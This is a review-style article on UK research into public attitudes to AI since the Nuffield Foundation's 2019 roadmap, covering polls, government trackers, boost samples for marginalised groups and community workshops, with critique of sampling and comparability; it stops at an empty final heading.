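# Public needs, values and attitudes on AI since the Nuffield Foundation's 2019 roadmap

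## What the 2019 roadmap asked for and what was known then

Research on public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) covers what people know about the technology, which uses they accept, and on what conditions. In the United Kingdom, public bodies, charities and companies have paid for such research since at least the mid-2010s, mostly opinion polls and workshops where members of the public discuss AI at length.

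In 2019 the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, published *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence: a roadmap for research*. The roadmap is by Jess Whittlestone, Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova, Kanta Dihal and Stephen Cave, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge.

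The Foundation had just set up the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body for research and public deliberation. The Foundation commissioned the roadmap to inform the Institute's work programme and help shape the wider research agenda. According to the Institute's 2018 founding prospectus, *Ensuring data and AI work for people and society*, the Foundation committed £5 million to the Institute. The Institute aimed to build evidence on how data and AI affect people, bring together "diverse voices" on the ethical issues, and define good practice. One of its five opening questions was how to protect vulnerable, marginalised or disadvantaged groups.

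The Cambridge team read more than 100 academic papers, along with policy documents and press articles, and held three workshops with at least twenty experts at each. They found wide agreement on values such as fairness and privacy, and a growing number of ethical codes built on them. In the Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of 'principles'*, the statement that accompanied the launch, Cave argued that such principles largely postpone the ethical debate, because they are vague and conflict in practice. The roadmap therefore sets researchers three tasks:

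- Clarify what terms such as privacy, bias and explainability mean to different disciplines, cultures and groups.
- Identify where the use of a technology serves one value and threatens another, and find legitimate ways to resolve the conflict.
- Gather better evidence on what the technology can do, how it affects different groups, and what those groups think, especially marginalised ones.

### Publics and public engagement

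Section 5.2 of the roadmap covers the needs and values of the communities that these technologies affect. Whittlestone and colleagues write of "publics" in the plural because scientists, activists, decision-makers and other groups each have their own perspective. They argue that talking about a single public draws attention to the dominant views and away from those at the margins. They also avoid contrasting a "lay public" with experts, since many different groups have relevant expertise.

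Whittlestone and colleagues' main argument concerns trade-offs between values. Some conflicts can be resolved by practical means, such as better technology or a delay. Others are true dilemmas, in which more of one value means less of another and somebody has to choose. In one of their examples, a hospital short of money gives a company access to patient records in exchange for software that diagnoses dangerous conditions faster. An economist might price the loss of privacy and the gain in health and compare the two. Whittlestone and colleagues accept such calculations as one input, but warn that the numbers can hide contested value judgements. They favour negotiating trade-offs through inclusive public deliberation, which requires knowing the values, hopes and concerns of everyone affected. Without that knowledge, decisions risk favouring the majority at the expense of minorities.

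The 2019 roadmap argues that teaching people how the technology works is not enough, and that people can understand how a system affects their lives without fully understanding how it works. It considers public engagement much more important, meaning polling, dialogue and deliberation that build mutual understanding between publics, researchers, developers and policymakers.

Engagement can collect two kinds of opinion. Uninformed views are the opinions people already hold. Informed views are the opinions they reach after learning about the subject. The roadmap describes five forms of engagement, which differ in the kind of view they yield:

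- Quantitative surveys measure how much people know and how this shapes their attitudes. They yield uninformed views.
- Collaborative online consultation can put trade-offs to many thousands of people, possibly as a game. It collects "top-of-mind" reactions, which are also largely uninformed.
- Qualitative surveys and interviews explore people's motives and what a technology means to them. The views are uninformed unless the researchers add an educational element.
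- Public dialogue with scenario planning begins with experts, who map out possible futures. Participants then respond to concrete outcomes, so their views are better informed than a poll's.
- Citizen fora bring citizens and experts together over several rounds to write recommendations for policymakers. They yield informed views. A citizens' jury, in which members of the public question expert witnesses and answer a set question, belongs to this type.

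Whittlestone and colleagues caution that every result is a snapshot: concern about data privacy, for example, might grow over a few years or disappear. They also caution that knowing what people value does not by itself resolve a trade-off. That knowledge is one part of a political process that may also draw on expert opinion, cost-benefit analysis and evidence about a technology's effects.

### Four tensions and a worked example

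The roadmap groups its questions for publics under four tensions, each between something the technology offers and something it may threaten.

| What the technology offers | What it may threaten | A question for publics |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate decisions and predictions | Fair and equal treatment | When would people accept a technology that works less well for some groups? |
| Personalised services and information | Solidarity and citizenship | In what contexts do people want options tailored to a profile they fit? |
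| Better and more efficient services | Privacy and control over one's own information | When do people endorse the use of their data to make services more efficient? |
| Convenience through automation | Self-actualisation and dignity | How do people experience the loss of particular jobs or tasks to automation? |

In the second tension, solidarity is threatened because public services depend on people sharing risks that nobody can foresee. If an insurer could forecast each person's future needs, those with good prospects would have less reason to support the rest. In the fourth, self-actualisation means the ability to carry out one's own life plans. That ability may suffer if people stop practising the skills they hand over to machines.

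The question about unequal performance shows what a survey and a citizens' jury could each contribute. Suppose a hospital can buy software that detects 90% of cases of a cancer in most patients but only 75% in an ethnic minority for whom few medical records exist. Doctors detect 80% in both groups, and the minority accounts for 5% of cases. The software would raise the overall detection rate from 80% to about 89% but lower the minority's rate from 80% to 75%.

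A survey could put this choice to thousands of people and vary the figures to find how wide the gap can get before support falls. With a large enough sample, it could also compare the answers of different groups. A poll of 1,000 people would include about 50 from a minority that makes up 5% of the population, and the margin of error for those 50 would be about 14 percentage points either way, compared with 3 for the whole sample. The overall result would mostly reflect how willing the majority is to accept a disadvantage that falls on other people.

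A jury would involve far fewer people and give them more time. Jurors could ask why the records are scarce, whether the hospital could collect more before it buys the software, and whether doctors could keep diagnosing the patients for whom the software does worse. Their questions might reveal a way to avoid the dilemma, which a poll with fixed answers would probably miss. The jury could give reasons and set conditions, but it could not show how many people in the country agree. A jury of 20 that mirrored the population would have only one member from the minority. With either method, the organisers would need to recruit extra people from that minority.

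### What research had found by 2019

In an appendix, Whittlestone and colleagues summarise seven British public engagement projects in one to three sentences each. The first is the Royal Society's project on machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from data instead of following fixed instructions. The one figure they report from it is that only 9% of the people surveyed had heard of machine learning.

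For the original report, *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017), Ipsos MORI interviewed 978 people aged 15 and over in their homes across Great Britain in early 2016. Only 9% knew the term "machine learning", but 89% had heard of at least one of eight uses that the interviewers described, most often speech recognition (76%). The low figure therefore reflects unfamiliarity with the term more than with the technology. Wording probably also explains much of the contrast with BEIS's *AI PR survey*, an online poll for the UK government in April 2019, in which only 7% had never heard of artificial intelligence.

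When asked about machine learning in general, 29% of respondents thought the benefits outweighed the risks, 29% thought the opposite and 36% saw them as equal. Opinion was much less evenly split on particular uses. For facial recognition to catch criminals, 61% saw more benefit than risk and 15% saw more risk. For driverless vehicles, 27% saw more benefit and 45% more risk, and for military robots that make their own decisions, 22% saw more benefit and 48% more risk. These differences don't show up in answers to a single question about the technology as a whole, and later national surveys, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), have asked about separate uses.

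Ipsos MORI also ran a small experiment within the survey. Interviewers asked half the sample to imagine a computer investing their retirement savings without human approval, and 24% felt comfortable with this. When the other half were told that an adviser would authorise each investment, 34% felt comfortable.

To gather informed views, the company held weekend workshops in London and Birmingham and evening groups in Oxford and Huddersfield, with a total of 73 participants, and later ran an online community of 244. Workshop participants showed little interest in how the algorithms work, but wanted to know who was behind a given use, who would benefit and whether it was necessary. One said, "I don't know how to fly an aeroplane, but I trust the pilot." This supports the roadmap's view that people can judge a technology without technical knowledge. However, some participants wanted to know exactly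 why an algorithm had refused somebody a mortgage, partly because an error might otherwise go unnoticed.

The second project came from the RSA (the Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce). *Artificial Intelligence*, by Balaram, Greenham and Leonard, examined how to engage citizens in the ethical use of automated decision-making. The roadmap summarises it as showing that very few people know how far such decisions influence their lives. In a 2018 YouGov survey reported in the RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI*, 32% knew that organisations use AI to make decisions, 14% knew of automated decisions in the workplace and 9% knew of them in criminal justice. Yet 60% opposed such systems in recruitment and criminal justice, so many of these respondents must have been reacting to something they had just heard of.

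The Cabinet Office, a central government department, studied how people weigh risk when government uses data science and machine learning in administrative decisions. It used a data game and a conjoint survey, in which respondents choose between options with varying features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Conjoint surveys are well suited to studying trade-offs, but the only result in the roadmap is that public awareness of data science is limited.

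The Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, wanted to know which kinds of commercial access to health data people would accept. For Ipsos MORI's *The One-Way Mirror* (2016), researchers held 16 workshops with 246 people, including doctors and patients with long-term conditions, and then interviewed 2,017 adults face to face. Workshop participants discussed real examples of data sharing, followed by hypothetical and deliberately provocative ones. Whittlestone and colleagues report that people are very concerned about commercial access when there is no clear public benefit. Ipsos' *Commercial access to health data* puts the same finding positively, saying that most people are in favour provided there is a clear public benefit and appropriate safeguards. A policymaker who read only one version could be misled, which mattered because the study was meant to influence a review for the health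 secretary, according to Hawkes's *Public supports commercial access to patient records when public benefit is clear* (2016).

Sarah Castell of Ipsos MORI, who later advised the Cambridge team on section 5.2, noticed that trust rose as workshop participants learned more. Her comment, in a press release carried by EuropaWire (2016), suggests that information has some effect on attitudes even if it isn't enough by itself, but she based it on observation rather than measurement.

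The remaining three summaries give less detail. The Health Research Authority and the Human Tissue Authority held dialogues in three locations on consent to share data and tissue for genomics. Participants feared that if the law later changed, their consent could end up contributing to a two-tier society in which people faced discrimination based on their genomes. The roadmap gives no findings for the other two. The Academy of Medical Sciences was still conducting a dialogue on AI in healthcare, and DeepMind, the AI company, had consulted the public and stakeholders on the principles that should guide its own behaviour.

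### What the review leaves out

The review is too brief to show how far the existing research answered the roadmap's questions. The Wellcome study went furthest towards answering them, because it explored when people accept the use of their data, by whom and for what purpose. None of the summaries covers the trade-off between average accuracy and equal treatment. Ipsos MORI chose not to examine employment in detail, so its work for the Royal Society provides little evidence on job losses. Its report cites earlier findings that the roadmap omits, including a 2014 survey in which 81% supported using robots in manufacturing and 18% supported using them to care for older people.

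The evidence also came from a small group of organisations. Ipsos MORI carried out the Royal Society, Cabinet Office and Wellcome studies. DeepMind ran its own consultation and, according to Doteveryone's *The public shaping the impacts of tech* (2018), commissioned citizens' juries from the RSA. The appendix omits these connections, though they do not discredit the results.

More seriously, the appendix leaves out the Royal Society survey's findings on differences between groups. The roadmap repeatedly asks how attitudes vary with demographic factors, and the survey had already answered part of that question. It found that 36% of men thought the benefits of machine learning outweighed the risks, compared with 22% of women. The figure was 40% in the highest social grades and 21% in the lowest.

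The review says almost nothing about marginalised groups. The executive summary singles out their perspectives, but the questions in section 5.2 refer only to "groups" and "demographic factors". The section also accepts "demographically representative groups" as a minimum substitute for consulting the people affected. A representative sample includes small groups only in proportion to their size, so majority views would again dominate, which Whittlestone and colleagues wanted to avoid.

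Participants in the studies mostly discussed disadvantage as something they feared for society. Besides the worry about a two-tier society, some people in the Wellcome workshops thought that companies might use even aggregate data to disadvantage vulnerable groups. Learning what those groups think requires asking them directly, as some later research has done. The Royal Society project came closest to this with its Huddersfield group of eight people, who were recruited because they relied on services such as healthcare and employment support. Three of them were permanently sick or disabled. Across all four workshops and groups, 17 of the 73 participants were Asian, Black or of mixed ethnicity, too few to show how views differ between ethnic groups. The survey could not be used to compare views by ethnicity or disability either, because Ipsos MORI collected respondents' sex, age, education,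 social grade and region, but not their ethnicity or whether they were disabled.

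## National surveys of attitudes to AI

The Cambridge team warned in 2019 that a survey shows opinion only at the time it is taken. Two British survey series have since repeated some questions, which gives an idea of how opinion has changed. The two series recruit respondents differently and ask different questions, and their results sometimes conflict.

### How the surveys work

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit that promoted trustworthy uses of data and AI, started the older series, the government tracker, at the end of 2021. Its successor in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the fourth wave in summer 2024. Three reports titled *Public attitudes to data and AI* cover the second wave (CDEI, 2022), the third wave, from August 2023 (CDEI), and the fourth (DSIT, 2024). Many of the questions are about data, and those about AI mostly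 treat it as a single technology. For example, respondents rate its overall impact on society from 0 to 10 and predict its effect on healthcare or jobs.

The second series, *How do people feel about AI?*, is a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute. In late 2022 they asked about 17 uses of AI, but showed each person only nine to keep the questionnaire to about 20 minutes. In late 2024 they asked everyone about eight uses, six from the earlier survey and two new ones: mental health chatbots and large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

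Respondents read a short description of each use, then rated how beneficial they thought it would be and how much it concerned them. The institutes scored both answers from 0 to 3 and subtracted concern from benefit to get a net benefit score. A respondent who found a use very beneficial (3) and somewhat concerning (2) would have a score of 1.

The two series also recruit people differently. The institutes used probability panels, which invite members at random. Kantar provided the panel in 2022 and the National Centre for Social Research in 2024. More than 200 people in each wave answered by telephone, because they were offline or preferred it. For the tracker, the research company Savanta surveyed people from a commercial online supplier and set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region and socio-economic grade. It also telephoned about 200 people who rarely use digital services. A quota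 sample can match the population on those characteristics and still contain too many people who are keen on technology.

Both series use weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population. Weighting can't correct for characteristics that nobody measured. In 2024 DSIT recruited extra people in Northern Ireland, who made up 11% of the online sample but only about 3% of the population, so each of their answers had a weight of roughly a quarter in the UK figures.

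A third survey, the DSIT Public Engagement Survey, began in November 2025. DSIT (2026) wrote to 83,694 randomly chosen addresses and obtained usable answers from 30,698 people, online or on paper. About one in five of the adults at those addresses took part. The survey is the first in a new series rather than a fifth wave of the tracker, and it takes over questions on digital skills from another department's Participation Survey.

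| | The institutes, 2022 | The institutes, 2024 | Tracker, 2024 | DSIT survey, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 4,010 | 3,513 | 4,947 online, 200 by telephone | 30,698 |
| Area | Great Britain | UK | UK | UK |
| Minimum age | 18 | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| Main sample | Probability panel | Probability panel | Online quotas | Random addresses |
| Main AI questions | 17 uses, nine per person | Eight uses, all per person | Overall impact and broad areas | Use, benefits, risks and legislation |

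The choice of sample probably affects the results a good deal. In summer 2024, 60% of the tracker's online respondents had used an AI chatbot in the past three months. A few months later, only 40% of the institutes' respondents had ever used a large language model for any of the tasks on a list. More than a year after that, 56% of respondents to DSIT's random-address survey had recently used AI that produces text or speech. The questions were not identical, but the most likely explanation for the differences is that people who join online quota surveys use chatbots more than average.

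### What changed from 2022 to 2024

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute found that concern rose between 2022 and 2024 for all six uses of AI covered in both surveys, while perceptions of benefit stayed about the same. The share of people concerned rose slightly for driverless cars, from 72% to 75%, and most for AI that helps decide who is eligible for welfare benefits, from 44% to 59%.

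Sampling error can't explain a rise of 15 percentage points. About half of the 2022 sample, some 2,000 people, answered the welfare question, and all 3,513 people in the 2024 sample received it. With samples of that size, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points. Weighting makes the estimates less precise, but even if it effectively halved both samples, the margin would be only about 4 points.

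The change from Great Britain to the UK does not explain much either. Northern Ireland is so small that including it would have added less than two percentage points even if everyone there had been concerned.

The change of panel is harder to rule out. Members of one panel may worry more than members of another, and the institutes call the comparisons indicative, not conclusive. However, the tracker also shows rising concern, and Savanta recruited respondents in the same way each time. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on society, a score of 0 to 3, rose from 20% in mid-2022 to 25% in August 2023. When CDEI and DSIT asked for one word to describe feelings about AI, about 9% of valid answers were "scary" in 2022, 12% in 2023 and 14% in 2024. At least some of the increase in concern is therefore probably real. One obvious possible cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two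 weeks after the institutes began their first wave.

Awareness that the welfare system uses AI barely changed, from 19% of respondents in 2022 to 18% in 2024, so most were judging something the questionnaire had just described to them. In the roadmap's terms, their views were uninformed. The rise in concern is more likely to reflect a general mood about AI, or about the benefits system, than new experience of automated decisions.

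The institutes also reported that benefits outweighed concerns for three of the six repeated uses in 2024, compared with five in 2022. This was a modest shift. Welfare eligibility, one of the two uses that moved, had a net benefit score of only 0.04 in 2022, and the first report classed it as evenly balanced. The other, robotic care assistants, fell to -0.07. Cancer detection and facial recognition for policing still had high scores, at 1.34 and 1.17, though both were slightly lower than in 2022.

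The share who said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%, well beyond sampling error. But people could tick as many answers as they liked, and in 2024 they ticked more items on several of the survey's lists, including items favourable to AI. For example, the share who saw speed as an advantage of AI in welfare decisions rose from 43% to 52%. Part of the 10-point rise for laws and regulations may therefore come from a panel whose members tick more boxes. The concern ratings don't have this problem, because each person gave a single answer.

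### Trends in the government tracker

The first wave, in 2021, was mainly about data. The table shows the online sample's answers to some of the questions that CDEI and DSIT repeated in later waves.

| | Mid-2022 | August 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of AI | 89% | 95% | 96% |
| Could explain AI at least partly | 57% | 66% | 71% |
| Expected AI to be good for healthcare | 57% | 51% | 52% |
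| Thought collecting and analysing data was good for society | 39% | 44% | 44% |
| Found data useful for products that benefit them | 53% | 57% | 58% |
| Trusted the NHS to act in their interest | 89% | 85% | 85% |

Familiarity with AI and use of it both grew quickly. The share of people using chatbots at least monthly in their personal lives rose from 34% in 2023 to 40% in 2024. Over the whole period, people became somewhat more positive about the use of data but more negative about AI. The tracker covers both attitudes, but policymakers shouldn't treat them as one.

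Trust in the government to act in people's interest rose from 31% to 38% between 2023 and 2024. The 2024 fieldwork began less than two weeks after a general election brought in a new government, so the rise may have little to do with data or AI.

CDEI reported that 14% of respondents in 2023 expected AI to have a positive impact on society, and DSIT reported 43% in 2024. This apparent rise is an artefact, because only scores of 8 to 10 counted as positive in 2023, while scores of 6 and 7 also counted in 2024. The negative category also became wider, so its apparent increase from 25% to 33% is unreliable too.

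### Where the surveys cannot be compared

Nearly identical questions can produce very different results in different surveys. In the tracker's 2024 wave, 44% agreed that collecting and analysing data is good for society, compared with 64% in DSIT's new survey. Agreement in the tracker had risen by only four points in nearly three years, so a real jump of 20 points in little more than a year seems unlikely. Most of the gap probably comes from the different samples and questionnaires. Treating the new survey as the tracker's next wave would therefore mean reporting a surge in public confidence that may not have happened.

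The ratings of AI's overall impact are also hard to compare because the scales differ. The most common answer in DSIT's new survey was 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, which is slightly below the middle. On the tracker's scale from 0 to 10, a 5 is exactly neutral.

The two series also differ on who is optimistic. In the tracker, graduates are more likely than other people to expect AI to be good for society. In the institutes' 2024 survey, graduates are less likely to think that benefits outweigh concerns for most of the uses. Both results come from regression analyses, which separate the effect of education from that of age, sex and other factors. Perhaps graduates like the idea of AI in general but are more critical when they read about a particular use, such as loan decisions. In both series, men are generally more positive than women, as Ipsos MORI had found for the Royal Society in 2016.

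Some results within the institutes' series are also hard to compare. The share of respondents who said an independent regulator should be most responsible for ensuring AI is used safely was 41% in 2022 and 58% in 2024, but respondents in 2022 could choose no more than two bodies, and the 2024 report mentions no such limit. The age pattern is more dependable because in both waves older people preferred a regulator, while younger people were more inclined to hold the developers responsible.

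### Do people want regulation, or just like the word?

Most people favour regulating AI whenever they are surveyed about it. In the institutes' 2024 survey, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators, not just companies, could stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. *Great (public) expectations*, polling published by the Ada Lovelace Institute in December 2025, found that 89% supported an independent regulator. In DSIT's new survey, 80% agreed that legislation was needed to make AI systems safer, 78% to make their development more transparent, 71% to reduce bias and 71% to prevent AI from replacing jobs.

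A sceptic could object that respondents did not have to choose between a law and cheaper services or earlier access to a product. DSIT's results give this objection some support. A law to prevent AI from replacing jobs would be far more sweeping than a law on transparency, yet support for the two differs by only seven points. Many respondents probably endorsed the aim of each law without thinking about the law itself.

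The institutes asked people about one trade-off, telling them that AI can make decisions faster and more accurately than humans, but that it may not always be possible to explain those decisions. Even after hearing this, 62% of people in 2024 wanted an explanation every time, including 37% who thought that humans should always make the decisions. Only 8% said that accuracy mattered more than an explanation. The 2022 results were similar.

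However, the question doesn't specify how much accuracy would be lost or what the decision is about. Someone might accept an unexplained cancer scan result but not an unexplained refusal of benefits. This is consistent with the answers about separate uses, where 41% worried about a lack of transparency in cancer detection, compared with 54% for welfare and loans.

In 2023, CDEI ran a conjoint experiment, the method the Cabinet Office had used before the roadmap. Each respondent saw five pairs of imaginary AI systems and chose one from each pair. The systems differed in their purpose, risk and advantage over other methods. Half the respondents also saw a safeguard against the risk, such as a promise that a human would always be responsible for decisions.

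The purpose of the AI accounted for more than 60% of people's choices, the risk for about 24% and the advantage for 13% to 15%. People favoured cancer detection and disliked AI marking homework or assessing borrowers. Safeguards made most risks matter less. For example, the risk of someone stealing personal information put people off less when they read that steps would be taken to keep it secure. But the purpose mattered just as much with or without safeguards. Rules may reassure people about a use they already accept, but these results give little reason to think they would make an unpopular use popular.

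In 2024 DSIT ran a similar experiment on data sharing. The organisations that shared and received the data drove more than 70% of choices, and safeguards drove 15%. People chose an option about 76% of the time when the NHS would receive the data, but about 30% of the time when a big technology company would. These results fit the institutes' finding that 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing personal data with private companies to train AI, and the Wellcome Trust's earlier research on health data, in which commercial access was the main obstacle to public support.

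Every option included a safeguard, so the 15% reflects choices between safeguards and isn't evidence that people care little about having one. DSIT also concluded that it matters little whether the data identify individuals, but the design could not really test this. Half the respondents read that all the data were anonymous and the other half that all the data were identifiable, so nobody chose between the two. In CDEI's 2022 research, identifiability was the most important consideration in people's willingness to share data.

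The objection is partly right. People want explanations even if that makes a system somewhat less accurate, and safeguards influence their choices. But neither series included a question on whether people would accept slower public services, higher prices or fewer products in return for stricter laws. The figures of 70% to 90% show that regulation is popular in principle, but not how much of that support would remain in a dispute over a particular bill.

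### What the government did

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the small number of companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but by December 2026 the government had not introduced a dedicated AI bill. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants international agreement on safeguards first and plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek common standards. In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

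The government has, however, tried to obtain some powers by another route. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This comes close to two powers in the institutes' 2024 survey, monitoring the risks of AI systems and obtaining safety information from developers. When the institutes published that survey, no law required developers to test their most general models regularly for safety risks.

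The manifesto pledge and the G20 plan are about the most capable systems, while much of the concern in the surveys is about more ordinary decisions, such as who gets a loan or a welfare payment. In the institutes' 2024 survey, 65% of respondents said that a procedure for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable. A law that applied only to a few leading developers would not necessarily provide such a procedure. In the same survey, 50% felt that current decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, and 27% felt that they did.

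## Research with marginalised groups

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023) reviewed 30 studies, mostly from the UK, and identified missing views, including those of minoritised ethnic groups, younger people and people outside Western countries. The Institute acknowledged that its 2022 survey with The Alan Turing Institute had too few Black and Asian respondents to represent their views well.

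Fourteen of the 30 studies were representative surveys. Only one was peer research, in which members of a community carry out the research themselves. That study looked at digital health services, and participants were concerned that nobody had told them about new services, let alone consulted them.

### Why national samples miss people

In the earlier example of the cancer-detection software, a poll of 1,000 people included only about 50 from the minority, too few for a precise result. Tripling the poll to 3,000 would reduce the minority's margin of error from about 14 percentage points to about 8, but most of the extra money would go on interviewing people from the majority.

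Online surveys, however large, exclude people who never use the internet. Researchers can give more weight to the older or poorer people who do answer, but those people are online and may see technology differently from people of the same age and income who are not.

### Boosting small groups

For their 2024 survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute used a boost sample, inviting extra people from several groups so that they could report those groups' answers separately. They then weighted the national figures so that each group counted in proportion to its share of the population. The final sample included 198 Black respondents, 433 Asian respondents, 1,319 people on low incomes and 962 people with low digital skills. Some people belonged to more than one group.

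A low income meant a household income of £1,500 a month or less, adjusted for household size. The institutes measured digital skills in five areas, such as communicating and problem solving, and classed people as having low skills if they could not do at least one task in each.

The institutes assessed nine survey providers and chose the one best able to reach people from different backgrounds, but its panel had only 353 Black members. The institutes invited all of them, and 198 took part, about half the target of 380.

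The table shows some of the differences that the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute found. The margins of error are for the group's figure, before weighting.

| Group | Opinion | Group | Everyone | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Concerned about facial recognition in policing | 57% | 39% | 7 |
| Asian | Concerned about facial recognition in policing | 52% | 39% | 5 |
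| Black | Concerned about AI assessing welfare eligibility | 71% | 59% | 6 |
| Black | See large language models as beneficial | 80% | 63% | 6 |
| Asian | See large language models as beneficial | 80% | 63% | 4 |
| Low income | See robotic care assistants as beneficial | 48% | 55% | 3 |
| Low digital skills | See large language models as beneficial | 41% | 63% | 3 |
| Low digital skills | Concerned about large language models | 38% | 47% | 3 |

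The usual formula for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people who gave a particular answer and n is the number who took part. The margin is about 7 percentage points either way for 57% of 198 people, and about 1.6 points for 39% of 3,513 people. The true figure is therefore probably between 50% and 64% for Black adults, and between 37% and 41% for all adults.

Weighting widens both ranges, but they would not overlap even if it halved the effective size of both samples, giving margins of error of about 10 points and 2 points. The same is true for Asian respondents. The survey is therefore good evidence that Black people and Asian people are each more concerned about facial recognition in policing than the public as a whole.

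The 5-point gap between Black and Asian people has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it isn't good evidence that Black people are more concerned. The results also don't show differences between, for example, people of Bangladeshi, Pakistani and Chinese origin, because the institutes counted them together as Asian. If the 433 Asian respondents divided evenly into five such groups, each would have about 87 members and a margin of error of more than 10 points.

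Black and Asian respondents were more likely than average to see benefits in large language models, mental health chatbots, driverless cars and robotic care assistants. People with low digital skills saw less benefit in large language models but were also less concerned about them, perhaps because fewer of them had an opinion either way. The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release on the results, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), is therefore too broad in saying that underrepresented groups reported more concern and saw AI as less beneficial.

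The result for income is more consistent. People on low incomes were less likely than the general public to see nearly all of the eight uses as beneficial. Their net benefit scores were still lower for most uses in a regression that controlled for age, sex, education, ethnicity and digital skills. The institutes suggest that this group may worry about access, fairness and bias in decisions that affect their finances, such as loans and welfare benefits.

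Black respondents also had lower scores for most uses, but the difference was not statistically significant once the analysis controlled for the other factors. Income or education may explain part of the difference. However, with only 198 people, the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. The scores also measure the balance of benefit and concern, so this result doesn't contradict the finding about concern over facial recognition. Asian respondents had higher scores than others for most uses, but not for facial recognition or cancer detection.

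### Reaching people who are offline

The government tracker's approximately 200 telephone interviews are with digitally excluded people, meaning those with little or no internet access or few digital skills. An online sample would have included few of them.

With 200 people, the margin of error is about 7 points, so a change of less than about 10 points between two waves could be due to chance. The interviews can therefore reveal a large gap between digitally excluded people and everyone else, but not whether pensioners who have never wanted the internet think differently from younger people who can't afford it.

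The institutes' 2024 survey reached fewer digitally excluded people than its figure of 962 suggests. Those 962 people had low digital skills, but about 800 of them answered online. The other 144 or so answered by telephone, making up 65% of the 222 telephone respondents. Most of this group can use the internet but find some tasks difficult, so the press release is misleading when it describes them as digitally excluded. The institutes say that people with few digital skills are probably underrepresented in their results.

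### Community-led research in three places

Public Voices in AI, a year-long research programme from 2024 to 2025, combined the institutes' survey, in which researchers chose the questions, with work in which participants had more say. According to the University of Sheffield's *Public Voices in AI*, community-run organisations played a key role in reaching people whom AI research often leaves out or whom AI affects badly. The programme also produced a review of how attitudes differ between groups and a workbook to help organisations include the public in their work on AI.

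The programme's main qualitative study took place in Belfast, Brixton in south London, and Southampton. The Ada Lovelace Institute worked with six local community researchers, two in each place, to reach people who "aren't normally asked about what they think". The researchers had experience in fields such as social care, community media and environmental campaigning. *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) describes how they helped plan the study in weekly two-hour meetings, recruited participants through charities, cafés, libraries and local events, and later helped analyse the results.

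Ninety-four people applied and 47 took part. The application form included questions on whether applicants had experienced poverty, had faced exclusion because of their citizenship status, were disabled, LGBTQIA+ or from a minoritised ethnic group, or belonged to a community that people in power did not listen to. About a third had experienced poverty, 26% were disabled and 19% had faced exclusion because of their citizenship status.

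At a first workshop in late November 2024, participants discussed what "public good" meant to them, without starting from AI. They then attended three online sessions about how AI works, its effects on society and how governments might regulate it. In December they met again to connect AI with the public good, using role play and imagined decisions. Some also kept diaries, recorded audio notes or gave interviews.

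### What participants said they needed

Many of the needs participants described had little to do with technology, such as lower energy and food bills, better housing and public services that worked. They were interested in AI where it might help with these things, for example by predicting demand for electricity. People from minoritised ethnic groups suggested a tool that recognised different types of hair, and one that corrected misinformation about religions and cultures on social media. Others wanted help with language barriers in public services.

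Some participants with ADHD or dyslexia already relied on AI. Emails that had taken them a whole day now took minutes, and they could check reports without asking anyone for help. These participants were among the most enthusiastic. However, at least two people in each place had joined partly because of their experience of ADHD or learning difficulties, and people AI had helped may have been keener to volunteer.

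In Southampton, participants imagined deciding how a care home should use AI. They were happy for it to handle medicine records, menus and orders for supplies, but only if staff could then spend more time with residents. They did not want it to replace human contact. In Brixton, where people face long waits for mental health care, the group decided unanimously that AI should not diagnose mental illness. One man in Belfast, who was waiting for a decision on his asylum claim, was frightened by the idea of the Home Office using AI to sift applications.

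The Belfast discussion of facial recognition is the clearest example of what the workshops added to the survey. In the institutes' 2024 survey, 88% of people in Northern Ireland saw the technology as beneficial for policing, close to the UK figure of 91%. Yet when a small group in Belfast played the part of decision-makers, they felt unable to introduce it, mainly because of Northern Ireland's unresolved history and their distrust of existing police oversight. They wanted a trustworthy system of accountability first. Other participants objected to creating another oversight body, and some preferred to spend the money on community policing.

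These results don't necessarily contradict each other. Somebody can think facial recognition helps find criminals and still not want the local police to have it. The survey question was about benefit, while the Belfast group had to decide whether to use the technology in a particular place.

O'Keeffe and colleagues combined the results from the three places into four broad expectations: AI should be fair and centred on people, meet human and community needs, take account of future generations, and be used only where it is necessary and effective. More specific demands included laws to monitor and address harms, a say for communities in decisions about AI, and shorter working hours where AI makes workers more productive. Discrimination and serious environmental damage were red lines.

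These are informed views, probably influenced by what participants learned in the online sessions. The sessions taught that AI is not neutral and not always right, and covered its environmental harms. Many participants were also active in charities or campaigns, especially in Belfast, where nearly half had links with organisations that support refugees and migrants. The study shows what some people in these communities want and why, but not how common their views are.

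### Does taking part change anything?

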